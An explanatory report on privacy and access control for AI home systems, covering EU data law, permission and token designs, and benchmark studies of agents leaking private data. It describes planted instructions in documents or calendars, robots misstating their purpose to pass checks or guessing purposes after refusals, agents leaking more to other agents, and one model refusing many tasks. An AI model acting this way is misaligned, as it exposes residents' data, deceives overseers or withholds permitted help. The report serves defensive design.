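Urquhart and Chen (2020) argue in *On the Principle of Accountability* that the GDPR's household exemption is narrowing while the idea of joint control is broadening, so a resident who sets up a device might share responsibility with its maker. They imagine a teenage son asking his father to erase compromising footage from the family's smart camera, and cite a Dutch ruling about social media as a sign that this could happen. The Data Act's preamble slightly supports the opposite view, because it treats a business that requests other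 people's data from a product as a controller but makes an exception for shared household use. It remains unclear whether Mia could bring a GDPR claim against Ben.

If the robot and the house system keep and process everything inside the home, no company handles the data, and the exemption may cover the whole exchange. Mia could then have no GDPR claim against anyone, even though this arrangement best protects the family from companies.

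### Consent, children and data minimisation

Consent is one of six legal bases a company can use for handling personal data. It has to be free, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Ben's tap on a consent screen can cover his own data, but it isn't obviously consent to handle Mia's.

For online services offered directly to children, the GDPR sets 16 as the age at which a child can consent alone, and countries may lower it to 13. Below that age, a parent has to give or authorize the consent. At 15, Mia could decide for herself in some countries, but her parents would decide in others. This rule may not apply to a door lock, though, because the company sold the lock to her parents and didn't offer Mia a service directly.

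A company could instead rely on "legitimate interests", either its own or Ben's. It must then weigh those interests against Mia's interests and rights, which the GDPR gives particular weight when the person is a child. This basis seems to suit a family's door log better than consent does, but the result of the weighing is harder to predict.

Joan's case raises a doubt about consent. A carer's agreement to be recorded at work may not be valid, because the GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. It is also doubtful whether Ana's monitoring of a paid carer is still "purely" household activity.

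Whatever the legal basis, the data minimisation principle limits a controller to the data necessary for its purpose. If the purpose is to check that Mia gets home safely, the robot's maker probably doesn't need seven exact arrival times. The Data Act's preamble similarly says that a third party should get only what the requested service needs, and recommends technology that runs the calculation where the data is held, so that nobody has to copy the records. For example, the house could compare each arrival with nine o'clock and return "late twice". A company that could have offered this, but offers only the full history, would have to justify that choice.

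### Q2 under EU law

Suppose Ben asks the lock company to send last week's log to the robot's maker. The door openings are covered data and Ben is a user of the lock, but the entries he requests are about Mia. The EU Data Act allows the company to release her personal data only if there is a valid basis under the GDPR, and the Act doesn't supply that basis. If the two laws conflict, the GDPR prevails.

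The preamble suggests either making the data anonymous or sending only the entries about the user, but neither works well here. Removing Mia's name from an entry at 16:10 on a school day wouldn't hide her from her father, so the entry might not count as anonymous. If the company sent only Ben's own arrivals, that wouldn't answer Q2. A cautious lock company might therefore refuse the part of the request that Ben cares about.

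The same condition applies when the company shows Ben the log in its own app. If the company believes it has a legal basis for showing him Mia's arrivals there, it can't easily say that he must never see them. It can still object that the robot's maker is a new recipient and that sharing the data with it needs a separate legal basis.

No court or regulator appears to have decided these points:

- whether a parent's interest in a week of a 15-year-old's arrivals outweighs the teenager's interest in privacy
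- whether a parent can consent to the transfer when the teenager objects
- whether Ben becomes a controller when he connects the robot to the log

The answers may differ between countries, because national law decides much of what parents can do on a child's behalf.

### Q3 under EU law

In Q3, the house system requests a record of what Ben told the robot last night. The system's maker can't demand this record for itself, because the request must come from Ben or someone acting for him. If the maker is a gatekeeper, it can't receive the data through the Data Act even when Ben asks.

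The Act is also unclear about how much of a conversation it covers. It applies to virtual assistants only insofar as they interact with a connected product or the service that goes with it, and the preamble excludes data unrelated to the use of such a product. That would cover Ben's instruction about the heating but not his complaint about Mia's grades. But the robot is itself a connected product, and talking to it is a way of using it, so the whole conversation is arguably covered. If the robot has stored only a summary, such as "Ben is away this weekend", its maker could argue that this is a conclusion, which the Act excludes. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on a home robot's memory.

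Ben can also use the GDPR's right to data portability for his own words. It lets a person receive personal data they have provided, and have one company send it to another where that is technically feasible. The right applies when the first company relies on consent or a contract to process the data, and gatekeepers can receive data this way. The transfer must not harm other people's rights, so the company might have to leave out what Ben said about Mia.

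## How can a permission be written so that it limits what is read?

Ana can limit what the robot learns by restricting who may ask for a record, when, and for what job, or by restricting how much of the record comes back. The platforms described so far mostly offer the first kind of limit. For Q2 the second may matter more, because Ben learns much less from "late once" than from seven exact times.

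### One rule in four stages

The simplest rule is a list of which machine may read what:

```
bedroom occupancy:   valet robot
front-door log:      valet robot
robot's memory:      house system
```

This allows all three queries. It also lets Joan get Mia's arrival times, since the list checks only the robot.

Roles fix that. Suppose an assistant can now read the three records only on behalf of a parent. Joan can no longer get the door log, but the rule also blocks her when she has medicine for Ana and wants the robot to check whether Ana is in the bedroom. The family could add a role for carers who may check the bedroom, then another for carers who may check the kitchen. *AI Agent Authorization*, from the makers of the open-source permission system OpenFGA, warns that roles multiply this way until each resource needs its own. It recommends recording relationships instead, such as "the robot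 can act on behalf of Ana", which Ana can remove without changing her own access.

A permission can also set conditions on time and place. The robot may check the bedroom for Ana, Ben or Joan, but only between 09:00 and 18:00 and only while it is upstairs. It may read today's entries in the door log but not last week's, and the house may search only the last 24 hours of the robot's memory. These conditions rule out Q2 and stop the robot from checking the bedroom at three in the morning. But at two in the afternoon the robot could still check from the landing and tell a caller over the intercom that Ana is in bed. And if the smoke alarm sounds at night, the robot can't find out whether anyone is asleep in the bedroom.

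The last stage adds a purpose. For Q1 the whole rule is now:

```
allow the valet robot to read bedroom occupancy
  if   it acts for Ana, Ben or Joan
  and  the time is between 09:00 and 18:00
  and  the robot is upstairs
  and  the purpose is housework or care
```

The check for the caller now fails, provided the robot states its purpose honestly. This also helps with Q3, since the house could ask about Ben's plans in order to set the heating but could not search for what he said about Mia. Choosing purposes of the right breadth is difficult. "Family safety" is broad enough to let Ben read the door log every week, while "heating" is too narrow to let the house check whether Ben is away so that it can leave a light on to deter burglars.

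### The read rule as a formula

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, join four conditions of this kind in one formula. They wrote it for documents that a company's AI agent retrieves, but it works for household records too:

```
Read_p(u, g, d, c) = 1   if  κ(d) ≤ C_p
                         and u ∈ ACL(d)
                         and scope(d) ∩ Θ_p(g) ≠ ∅
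                         and purpose(c) ∈ Purpose_p
                   = 0   otherwise
```

A result of 1 means the agent may read the record. Here *p* is the security profile, from Low to Very High, and *c* is the context of the request. Suppose the family uses the Medium profile and sorts its records into classes from 1 (ordinary) to 3 (sensitive).

| Symbol | Meaning | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
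| u | The person who started the request | Ben | Ben |
| g | The agent making it | Valet robot | Valet robot |
| d | The record | Bedroom occupancy now | Last week's front-door log |
| κ(d) | The record's class | 2 | 3 |
| C_p | The highest class that the profile admits | 2 | 2 |
| ACL(d) | The people on the record's access list | Ana, Ben, Joan | Ana, Ben |
| scope(d) | The part of the home that the record covers | Upstairs | Entrance |
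| Θ_p(g) | The parts that this agent may read about | Upstairs, entrance | Upstairs, entrance |
| purpose(c) | The purpose of the request | Housework | Checking on Mia |
| Purpose_p | The purposes that the profile admits | Housework, care | Housework, care |

For Q1 all four conditions hold, so the result is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. For Q2 Ben is on the access list and the scopes overlap, but the record's class is too high and the purpose isn't on the list, so the result is 0 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Either failure alone would make it 0. To let Q2 through, the family would have to move the door log to class 2 and add "checking on Mia" to the purposes. Ben would then get the whole week, because the formula decides only whether the robot may read the record, not how much of it.

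The formula fits a home badly in two ways. It has no symbol for the data subject, so Mia's wishes count only if somebody builds them into the access list or the class. The scope condition is also loose, because any overlap satisfies it. If the robot may read only about the entrance, but the house keeps one motion log for the entrance and Mia's room, the robot can read the entire log. For writing to memory, Tripathi and colleagues require the item's scope to lie completely inside the agent's. A household should probably use that stricter condition for reading as well.

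The researchers tested the full system, of which this formula is one part, on 1,936 actions by AI agents in simulated business tasks. It blocked, held for approval or redirected 94.8% of the 842 actions that broke a policy, compared with 67.1% for a simpler system that used roles and a list of permitted tools. It also interfered with more legitimate actions (4.2%, compared with 2.1%), and agents finished fewer of their tasks (86.9%, compared with 90.7%). These figures come from one set of tests that the researchers designed themselves, so results in a home could be quite different.

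In the tests on reading too much, the system caught 111 of 116 attempts, and the main cause of the misses was a document with the wrong label. The paper separates errors of this kind from errors in the rule:

Pr(bad request allowed) ≤ Pr(wrong facts) + Pr(bad request allowed, given the right facts)

A correct rule removes only the last term. If a resident files the door log under class 1 by mistake, the formula will still allow access to the record of Mia's week, even though it works as written.

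### Why a stated purpose proves little

The condition purpose(*c*) is the weakest of the four because the robot supplies its value. A robot that requests the door log can give its purpose as "housework", which is a reasonable description if its language model is planning dinner around Mia's arrival.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a checking layer between an agent and its tools. Every request must declare an intent, but they don't trust the declaration because the model supplies it. The declaration still ties a permission to one purpose from a list that a person approved in advance, so a permission issued for laundry won't work for a request labelled "visitors". It also leaves a record, so if the log contains forty laundry checks on a day when nobody did any washing, Ana can raise this with the robot's maker.

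To check the robot's stated purpose, the house needs evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's word. It could confirm that the washing machine finished within the last hour, that the robot is upstairs, and that Ben gave it a task this morning. These facts would make the stated purpose more believable, but even a robot that is carrying laundry could tell a caller who is in bed.

The house can also check where the details of a request came from. Under *AGENTCAP*, whoever writes the policy can mark details as protected, such as the recipient of a payment. The layer then rejects a protected value if it appears only in untrusted material, such as a document in which an attacker has planted an instruction. A household could protect the name of the person whose records the robot requests. A request for Mia's arrival times would then fail if her name appeared only in a note inside a parcel, but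 would pass if Ben had asked for them aloud.

Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information that helps an agent choose within a permission from authority to widen it. The robot can learn from the family calendar which bedroom a guest is using. If somebody writes in the calendar that the robot should share the door log with Joan, that doesn't give her access.

### Passing on a smaller permission

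At nine in the morning, Ana lets the valet robot read bedroom occupancy until noon. It has asked a cleaning robot to vacuum upstairs by 10:30, so the cleaning robot also needs to know whether the bedroom is free. Handing over the valet robot's own token would be easiest, but it would give the cleaning robot an extra hour and a half of access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a common weakness in chains of agents, which often pass on authority without explicitly narrowing it. Engineers call this narrowing "attenuation".

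Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, points out that the holder of an ordinary OAuth token can't narrow it. Only the authorization server can, so the valet robot would have to go back to the server for every errand it shared. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that its holder can narrow alone. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, and a request succeeds only if they all hold. Its security depends on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. In Ana's case:

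1. The house keeps a secret key *K*. It gives the new token a random identifier *n* and computes s₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*).
2. It adds Ana's conditions, using each code as the key for the next one: s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "bedroom occupancy only") and s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 12:00"). The valet robot receives the identifier, both conditions and s₂.
3. The valet robot computes s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 10:30"). It gives the cleaning robot the identifier, all three conditions and s₃.
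4. The cleaning robot sends all of this with its request. The house starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and checks that it arrives at s₃. Then it checks the conditions against the request and the clock.

To remove the 10:30 limit, the cleaning robot would need s₂, which it can't derive from s₃. It could add "before 15:00", but the earlier limits would still apply.

Macaroons have some drawbacks. Anyone who copies one can use it, unless a condition ties it to a particular device. The house also has to keep a count to limit the number of checks. Any other service that verifies the token needs the secret key, and could use it to forge new tokens. This is harmless while only the house verifies tokens, but awkward if the sensor maker's cloud does too.

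Prakash avoids sharing the key by using public-key signatures, which a service can verify but not create. Each agent in the chain adds a signed block that names the next agent, narrows the permission and states the reason for passing it on. The token travels with MCP or A2A requests and grows by 340 to 380 bytes at each step. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests tokens of either type and gives the example of one that allows reading a single project folder and nothing else. Both are proposals, so a household can't expect its robots to support them yet.

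#### What counts as smaller

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao set exact conditions for a permission that one agent passes to another. The new permission must cover the same action and resource as the original, allow no more calls, expire no later, and allow fewer further handovers. Suppose Ana's permission allows 20 checks until noon and one handover. The cleaning robot could receive three checks until 10:30 and no handovers, but not three checks until 13:00.

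The requirement to keep the same resource is a little rigid. If Ana had given the valet robot access to occupancy data for the whole upper floor, the robot couldn't pass on access to the bedroom alone. Tripathi and colleagues instead limit the access passed on to what both agents may read. If the household never allowed the cleaning robot to read about Mia's room, it doesn't gain that access by working for the valet robot.

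A robot can get around a limit on the number of calls by sharing its allowance with other robots. If the valet robot has 20 calls left, it could give 15 to each of two cleaning robots. Neither exceeds 20, but together they have 30. The house therefore has to set aside each share as the valet robot passes it on, and keep the total at 20.

A permission can also grow when software translates it. Ana approves "bedroom, until noon", and the house's maker turns this into a token with the scope `occupancy:read`, which covers every room. The house then checks the token correctly and lets the robot read about Mia's room. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement in set notation. In slightly simplified form, it is:

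α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ *Allowed*(*P*)

*P* is the policy that Ana approved, *M*(*P*) is the token and checks that implement it, and *E* is everything those checks let through. The function α describes those effects in the same terms as the policy, so that software can compare the two. Here the checks let through the reading from Mia's room, which the policy does not allow, so the translation fails the test.

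### Limiting the answer

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that Ben may ask about Mia's week. She came home at 16:10 on Monday, 16:05 on Tuesday, 16:20 on Wednesday, 21:40 on Thursday, 17:30 on Friday, 18:15 on Saturday and 15:00 on Sunday. The answer could take several forms.

| Form | What Ben gets | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Home by nine every day? No." | Mia was late at least once |
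| Count | "Late once" | How often, but not which day |
| Time range | "Between 15:00 and 21:40" | Her earliest and latest arrivals |
| Full log | All seven times | Her routine, and that Thursday was different |

If Ben is worried about late nights, the count is probably enough for him to start a conversation. The time range reveals more than it seems to, because it includes the latest arrival to the minute. Rounding the times to the nearest hour or two would make it less revealing.

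Several small answers can together reveal an exact record. If Ben knows that Mia came home between 16:00 and midnight on Thursday, he can find the exact minute with nine yes-or-no questions, because each can halve the 480 possibilities (2⁹ = 512). Counts can also be combined. If Ben learns that Mia was never late from Monday to Wednesday but was late once from Monday to Thursday, he knows she was late on Thursday. The house should therefore fix the cut-off at nine o'clock and the period at a whole week, instead of letting the asker choose them.

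Two data sources can reveal more together than either does alone, as the door log and Mia's bedroom light do. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, a policy can forbid an agent from holding particular permissions together in one session. A household could apply this rule to the permissions for the door log and the bedroom sensors, though the robot could still combine answers it had saved from separate sessions.

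If a permission limits the form of an answer, the software that sends the answer must be unable to use any other form. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the internet company Cloudflare, describes an agent that checks a company's accounts and reports to a finance channel. The report has a size limit and can contain only a status and some totals, with no field for free text. The agent never writes directly to the channel. Ordinary software validates and stores the report, and the agent gets an identifier that lets it post only that report.

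For Q2 the house could store `late_days: 1` and give the robot an identifier that sends the result to Ben's phone. The robot's language model then can't add that Mia seemed upset on Thursday. For Q3 the robot could return two dates, `away_from` and `away_until`, which are enough to set the heating. This works only if the maker chooses the fields carefully, and Silverlock acknowledges that a format that can hold more information than necessary can still leak.

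Q1 already has a very small answer, but even that can have large consequences. Suppose the house changes Q3 to "Did Ben say that Joan may come in?" and unlocks the door if the robot replies "yes". The reply discloses almost nothing about Ben, but it lets someone into the home. Zhou and Zhang warn that restricting a source to "yes" or "no" doesn't establish what the source may authorize. The house would still have to check that Ben had permission to admit Joan and that the robot was a proper channel for his decision.

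### What a refusal gives away

Suppose Mia can mark an evening as private, and Ben asks every day whether she was home by nine. The house answers "yes" for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday but refuses for Thursday, so Ben now knows which evening to ask her about. Q1 has the same problem if the house refuses only while Ana is resting, because the robot can infer from a refusal that she is in the bedroom.

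The house can avoid this by making the decision independent of what the record contains. It would answer the nine o'clock question for every evening or for none. For Q1 it could reply "don't go in" both when the room is occupied and when the asker has no permission, at the cost of some laundry left in the corridor. Both replies should take the same time, because a very quick refusal may show that the house never had to look anything up. (A2A's rule that the house must settle what a caller may see before it searches has a similar aim.)

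It is harder to decide whether a refusal should include its reason. The sample code from Tripathi and colleagues returns the failed condition along with the refusal. An honest robot can use this to correct a mistake, but a robot that is told only its purpose was wrong can try other purposes until one works. MCP names the missing permission, which also reveals what kinds of record the house keeps. It is safer to send the robot a plain refusal and write the reason to a log that the family can read, but then a robot that needs a different permission would not be told which one to request. The household might reasonably give reasons for Q1 and withhold them for Q2.

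Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's layer logs the exact reason for each refusal and lowers the agent's trust score. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with each refusal, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27, when the layer suspends the agent. This would quickly stop a robot that was guessing at purposes, but it could be harsh on one that simply makes mistakes. Each normal call recovers only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so after a single refusal the robot would need 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8.

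### Emergency access

The time limit in the third stage stops the robot from checking the bedroom during a fire at night. Adding another condition with "and" can't fix this, because it can only narrow the access the rule allows. Emergency access needs a separate rule joined with "or".

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) mentions research on emergency delegation, in which particular circumstances temporarily override the standard policy. In the household, with a review afterwards, it could work as follows:

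1. Something triggers the access. A smoke alarm is a good trigger because the house can verify it. In other cases a resident has to declare the emergency, as Ben might if it is eleven at night and Mia isn't answering her phone.
2. The permission covers only what could help now, such as which rooms are occupied or when the front door last opened. It doesn't include last week's log.
3. The house immediately tells everyone in the family who declared the emergency and what the robot has read.
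4. The access ends after half an hour unless someone renews it.
5. The next day, somebody other than the person who declared the emergency reviews it. If Ben declared it, Ana and Mia look at his reason and at the list of records. If they find that there was no emergency, he can't declare another one alone.

The robot's ordinary permission should stay the same during an emergency. In Silverlock's design, nobody can widen a task while it is running, so broader access always requires a new task with its own limits. A separate emergency permission can expire without anyone having to remember to restore the old settings.

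Like notification, a later review offers little protection if Ben is controlling and runs the account, because he could declare an emergency every night and ignore the review. Automatic triggers are somewhat safer, but he could set one off by pressing the test button on the smoke alarm.

### Where the rule comes from

A household could write its rules by hand, approve each use itself, or let software either derive the rules from each task or predict them from past choices.

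Writing rules by hand gives Ana the most control, but the software can only check conditions it can observe, so it can't apply a rule like "unless Mia has had a bad day." A rule may also lose its meaning when someone turns it into code. Silverlock reduces the work with templates. A person defines a type of task once, for example with permission to read three named tables for ten minutes, and each run gets a new permission from that template. Ana would need one template for laundry instead of one for each basket. Software can later suggest removing a permission that many successful runs never used. Granting a permission because the robot keeps requesting it needs more caution, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

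Rules derived from the task work well in Q1. A robot told to "put the laundry away" has a reason to check the bedroom but no reason to read the door log. Such rules can't protect Mia in Q2, because the task is to find out when she came home, and a rule derived from it would grant what Ben asked for.

Approval at each use lets a person consider the circumstances, which is useful for rare requests such as Q2 but works badly for common ones. Silverlock compares it with Windows User Account Control, which asked people to confirm so many harmless actions that they began to ignore the prompts. If the robot asks Ana before each of fifteen room checks a day, she will soon tap "yes" without reading. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one clear request, but neither helps if the prompt for Q2 goes to Ben.

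### Predicting permissions from past choices

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether software could answer these prompts for people. They asked 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for travel, finance, health, the home and other areas. For each piece of data, they could always share it, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that it didn't need.

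The predictor combines two methods. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, receives a person's earlier decisions along with their age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. A second program looks for people who made similar choices, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. When its confidence is high, the second program passes its suggestions to the language model as additional examples.

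The researchers tested the predictor on questions it had not seen, and it matched 85.1% of people's decisions. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Suppose the robot makes 100 requests and Ana would refuse 30. At those rates, the predictor would wrongly grant four or five and wrongly refuse about ten. A wrong grant could be the more serious error, since it might disclose a week of someone's movements, while a wrong refusal might leave a bedroom uncleaned.

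Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the predictor answered only the requests where its confidence was highest, but these were just 25.9% of the total. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26 and get one or two wrong. The other 74 would still go to a person, so most of the prompts the system is meant to reduce would remain.

Accuracy would be lower for new users, since it was 66.9% without any earlier decisions from a person. People had allowed about 69% of the requests in the test data, so a program that granted every request, including those people refused, would have scored slightly higher. Having a person's decisions on one to four questions raised accuracy to 77.7%. A family might therefore want to answer the robot's prompts themselves for the first few days.

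#### What the accuracy leaves out

The predictor's task was easier than a household's would be. Wu and colleagues trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, but more than half of the participants' answers were for one occasion only. People may well have given those answers when they found the choice difficult or thought it depended on the circumstances, and Q2 seems likely to be such a case.

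The predictor was 80.1% accurate in the smart-home category, the lowest figure the researchers report for any category. This was mostly because it was too cautious, refusing 23.8% of the smart-home requests that people had allowed. The only smart-home tool in the study's breakdown is a lighting controller, so the result provides little evidence about bedroom sensors, door logs or remembered conversations, where a wrong grant would do more harm.

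A correct prediction can also repeat a person's mistake. Participants overshared more often than they undershared. When they wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. If Ana once allowed the robot to read the whole door log because a prompt made it sound necessary, the predictor would count that as her preference.

The largest problem for Q2 is that the software would learn from Ben's choices about Mia's data, whereas the participants made choices about data that an assistant would use on their own behalf. A predictor trained on Ben's past approvals might be right every time about what he would allow, and so give him Mia's arrival times without asking anyone. For Q1, where mistakes do fairly little harm, a household could let the predictor decide when it is confident. For Q2 and Q3, it could let the predictor refuse requests but not grant them, and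 send all other requests to the people the records describe.

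## Do language models withhold information from other assistants?

Language models sometimes withhold information from other assistants, but a household can't rely on it. In the test with the most recent models, the best agent disclosed something private in about a third of the tasks, and the worst in more than nine out of ten. Clear instructions help a lot with some models and very little with others. The eight main tests discussed here used offices, personal apps or a simulated social network, not a home, so their results apply to Ana, Ben and Mia only by analogy.

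The permissions described so far work best when ordinary software applies them before a language model sees the record. But the house's model often has a good reason to see it. For example, the model needs the door log to answer Ana when she asks when the front door last opened. If the robot then sends Q2 as an A2A message, the same model writes the reply while it can still see the log, so enforcing the permissions depends on its judgement. Similarly, when the model answers Q1, no access rule stops it from adding that Ana has a headache.

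### Does it matter that a machine is asking?

A model might withhold a record from a person and give the same record to another machine. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, June 2026) tested this with 222 scenarios about medical, financial, legal and company records. In each scenario, the model received a file of invented personal data, such as diagnoses and account numbers, a policy for handling it, and a request. One sentence stated whether the answer would go to a person using a secure portal or to an automated AI agent working with other agents. The model replied either in ordinary text or in JSON, the structured format of the tool call shown earlier. The data and the policy stayed the same across these variations.

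GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each answered all 222 scenarios in all four versions, and Mistral Large answered 200 of them. The four models produced 3,464 interactions in total. The table shows the share of answers that leaked information.

| Recipient | Text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

In text, the share of answers that leaked nothing fell from about one in six when the recipient was a person to one in nineteen when it was an agent. A model might refuse to give a person any patient identifiers but give an agent the full record, or mask a social security number for a person but write it out for an agent. The leak rate rose most for medical records (from 59.0% to 83.0%) and financial records (from 79.0% to 98.7%). Company and legal records leaked more than 96% of the time even to a person, so their rate could not rise much further.

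The JSON average looks flat partly because two of the models moved in opposite directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked about 10 points more to an agent than to a person, and Llama 3.3 about 10 points less. A household therefore can't rely on the JSON format to stop its model from leaking information. El Yagoubi and colleagues also saw models treat the names of JSON fields as a list of information to supply. If the reply to Q1 has a field called `reason`, the model could well put Ana's headache in it.

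#### How far to trust the effect

The scenarios were adversarial, which is why even the human recipient got private data so often. A separate evaluation without that pressure found leaks in 12% of cases. All four models date from 2024. In text, Llama 3.3 had the largest increase, from 68.0% to 91.0%. But a more controlled check found no significant effect, so the researchers treat the effect as unconfirmed for that model.

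It's also unclear whether the models were reacting to the requester being a machine. In a follow-up with 100 scenarios, GPT-4o answered an ordinary person, an AI agent or a human software engineer whose description sounded as technical as the agent's. It leaked an average of 4.2 fields to the ordinary person, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was too small to rule out chance, so a technical setting may be enough to make the model less careful. The distinction hardly matters for the family, because a robot's request to a house system is highly technical anyway.

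The researchers suggest that, because safety training mostly uses conversations with people, the parts of a model that hold back personal data may become less active when the reader is a machine. They tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. When they switched off a single attention head, one of the many components that determine which earlier words the model draws on, the model revealed a social security number to a person. Copying activity from a prompt about a human reader into one about an agent restored the model's caution. The result is preliminary and comes from a single model, which the researchers describe as the least susceptible to the effect they were trying to explain.

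### What agents tell each other on the way to an answer

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, February 2026) seems to show a much larger gap. It tested the same four models and GPT-4o mini on 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. One agent coordinated each task and passed part of it to another. A typical task came with 29 sensitive fields, of which the agents needed three. Messages between the agents leaked in 68.8% of the 4,979 runs, while final answers to the user leaked in 27.2%. All five models leaked more between agents than in final answers. The rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 28.1% between agents and 3.3% in final answers, and for Mistral Large 96.2% and 47.5%.

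In 41.7% of the runs, the agents exchanged information they shouldn't have, but none of it appeared in the answer to the user. These were about three-fifths of all the runs with a leak. If the same were true at home, Ana would miss most of the leaks even if she read everything the robot told her.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the recipient, though. We would expect the message between agents to contain more than the final answer, because a coordinator has to tell the other agent enough to do its part, while the final answer may be as short as an appointment time. *AgentLeak* also counts unnecessary sharing between two agents in the same system as a leak. That is usually a minor problem if one company makes both agents, but if Ben's robot and the house system come from different companies, the same message gives Mia's data to a company that didn't have it before.

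Half of the scenarios included an attack, but attacks don't seem to explain the high rate. Without them, messages between the agents leaked in 69.3% of runs. (The paper does attribute the high rate to attacks, because a smaller test without any found leaks in 28% to 35% of messages. The two tests used different sets of scenarios, which may be the real reason.)

Each added agent is another possible recipient of private information. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios on systems of two to ten agents, with no attacker. The overall leak rate hardly changed, ranging from 60.6% to 62.8%. But disclosures to added agents rose from 0% in the two-agent system, which had none, to 52.2%. For example, the house might properly tell the valet robot that Ana is asleep, and the valet robot might then tell the cleaning robot, which only needs to know to vacuum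 somewhere else.

### Newer models still leak

The models in the two studies by El Yagoubi and colleagues are now about two years old. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a test of much newer models in October. Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, has 936 tasks in which an agent works with email, calendars, documents, messages and travel bookings. For each task, the researchers listed the facts to withhold and the people who shouldn't receive them, but didn't show the agent this list.

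In one example, a recruiting coordinator asked the agent to update a hiring manager on the candidates. The notes said that one applicant had a criminal record for a minor offence. GPT-6 Astra mentioned the record in the email, although the manager had only asked where each candidate stood.

They tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. These are eight of them:

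| Model | Agent software | Leaked in a single run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
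| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All 12 combinations completed more than 93% of the tasks, so the leaks had little to do with competence. The agent software also affected the leak rate. Claude Opus 5 leaked 11 points more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a buyer can't predict how often a house system will leak just from knowing which model it uses. The last column matters for anything the robot does every day, because a system that handles Q1 well on Monday may still mention the headache on Thursday.

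These rates are higher than a household should expect from everyday requests, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked. They also reworded the instructions to encourage leaks without asking for anything private, for example by requesting a briefing that makes sense on its own.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested a setting a little closer to home life. Its benchmark, AgentCIBench, released in June, gives an agent access to one person's messages, calendar, maps, to-do list, code editor and shopping. Each of the 117 scenarios has some items that the agent must share and others that it must not. Of 15 agents, 12 leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and included everything required in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required most often,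 in 96.6%, but leaked in 98.3%.

A low leak rate can also come from refusing to help. GPT-5.4 leaked information in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them. Among the scenarios it attempted, it leaked in 32.4%. Similarly, a house system that never reports whether the bedroom is free would protect privacy, but the laundry would not be delivered there.

In most of this test, the agents read the contents of the apps as text and wrote a single reply. When Goel and Gurevych had Claude Opus 4.7 operate the apps itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a reply. In one of those 6, a user who was going out asked it to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent all 12, including errands involving the vet and the dry cleaner, which the researchers had marked as private. The request was vague, but people often give household robots vague requests.

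In both benchmarks, the leading Claude and GPT models leaked information less often than Gemini and Grok models. This gives buyers some basis for choosing, though none of these products is a house system.

### Private details attached to useful ones

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest evidence of what kinds of information models fail to withhold. The researchers published the benchmark in July and later added models from September. It has 265 scenarios in which a team shares an AI system, in workplaces such as hospitals, universities and public offices. The researchers labelled every fact twice, once for whether it should affect the task and once for which people may see it. These labels could easily differ for Q2. Mia's arrival times are certainly relevant to Ben's question, but their relevance doesn't determine whether he may have them.

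With a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, leak rates depended mostly on how relevant a fact seemed:

- Personal facts with no connection to the task: 0.2%
- Private details attached to a fact that the task needed: 35.7%
- Facts that seemed to matter but shouldn't have affected the decision: 42.9%

In one of the paper's examples, a scheduling agent needs the hours when a colleague is busy, ten to eleven, but not the reason, which is a medical appointment. Ana's headache is likewise the reason behind the answer to Q1. The house probably wouldn't mention Ben's salary when the robot asks about the bedroom, but it might well explain why Ana is in bed.

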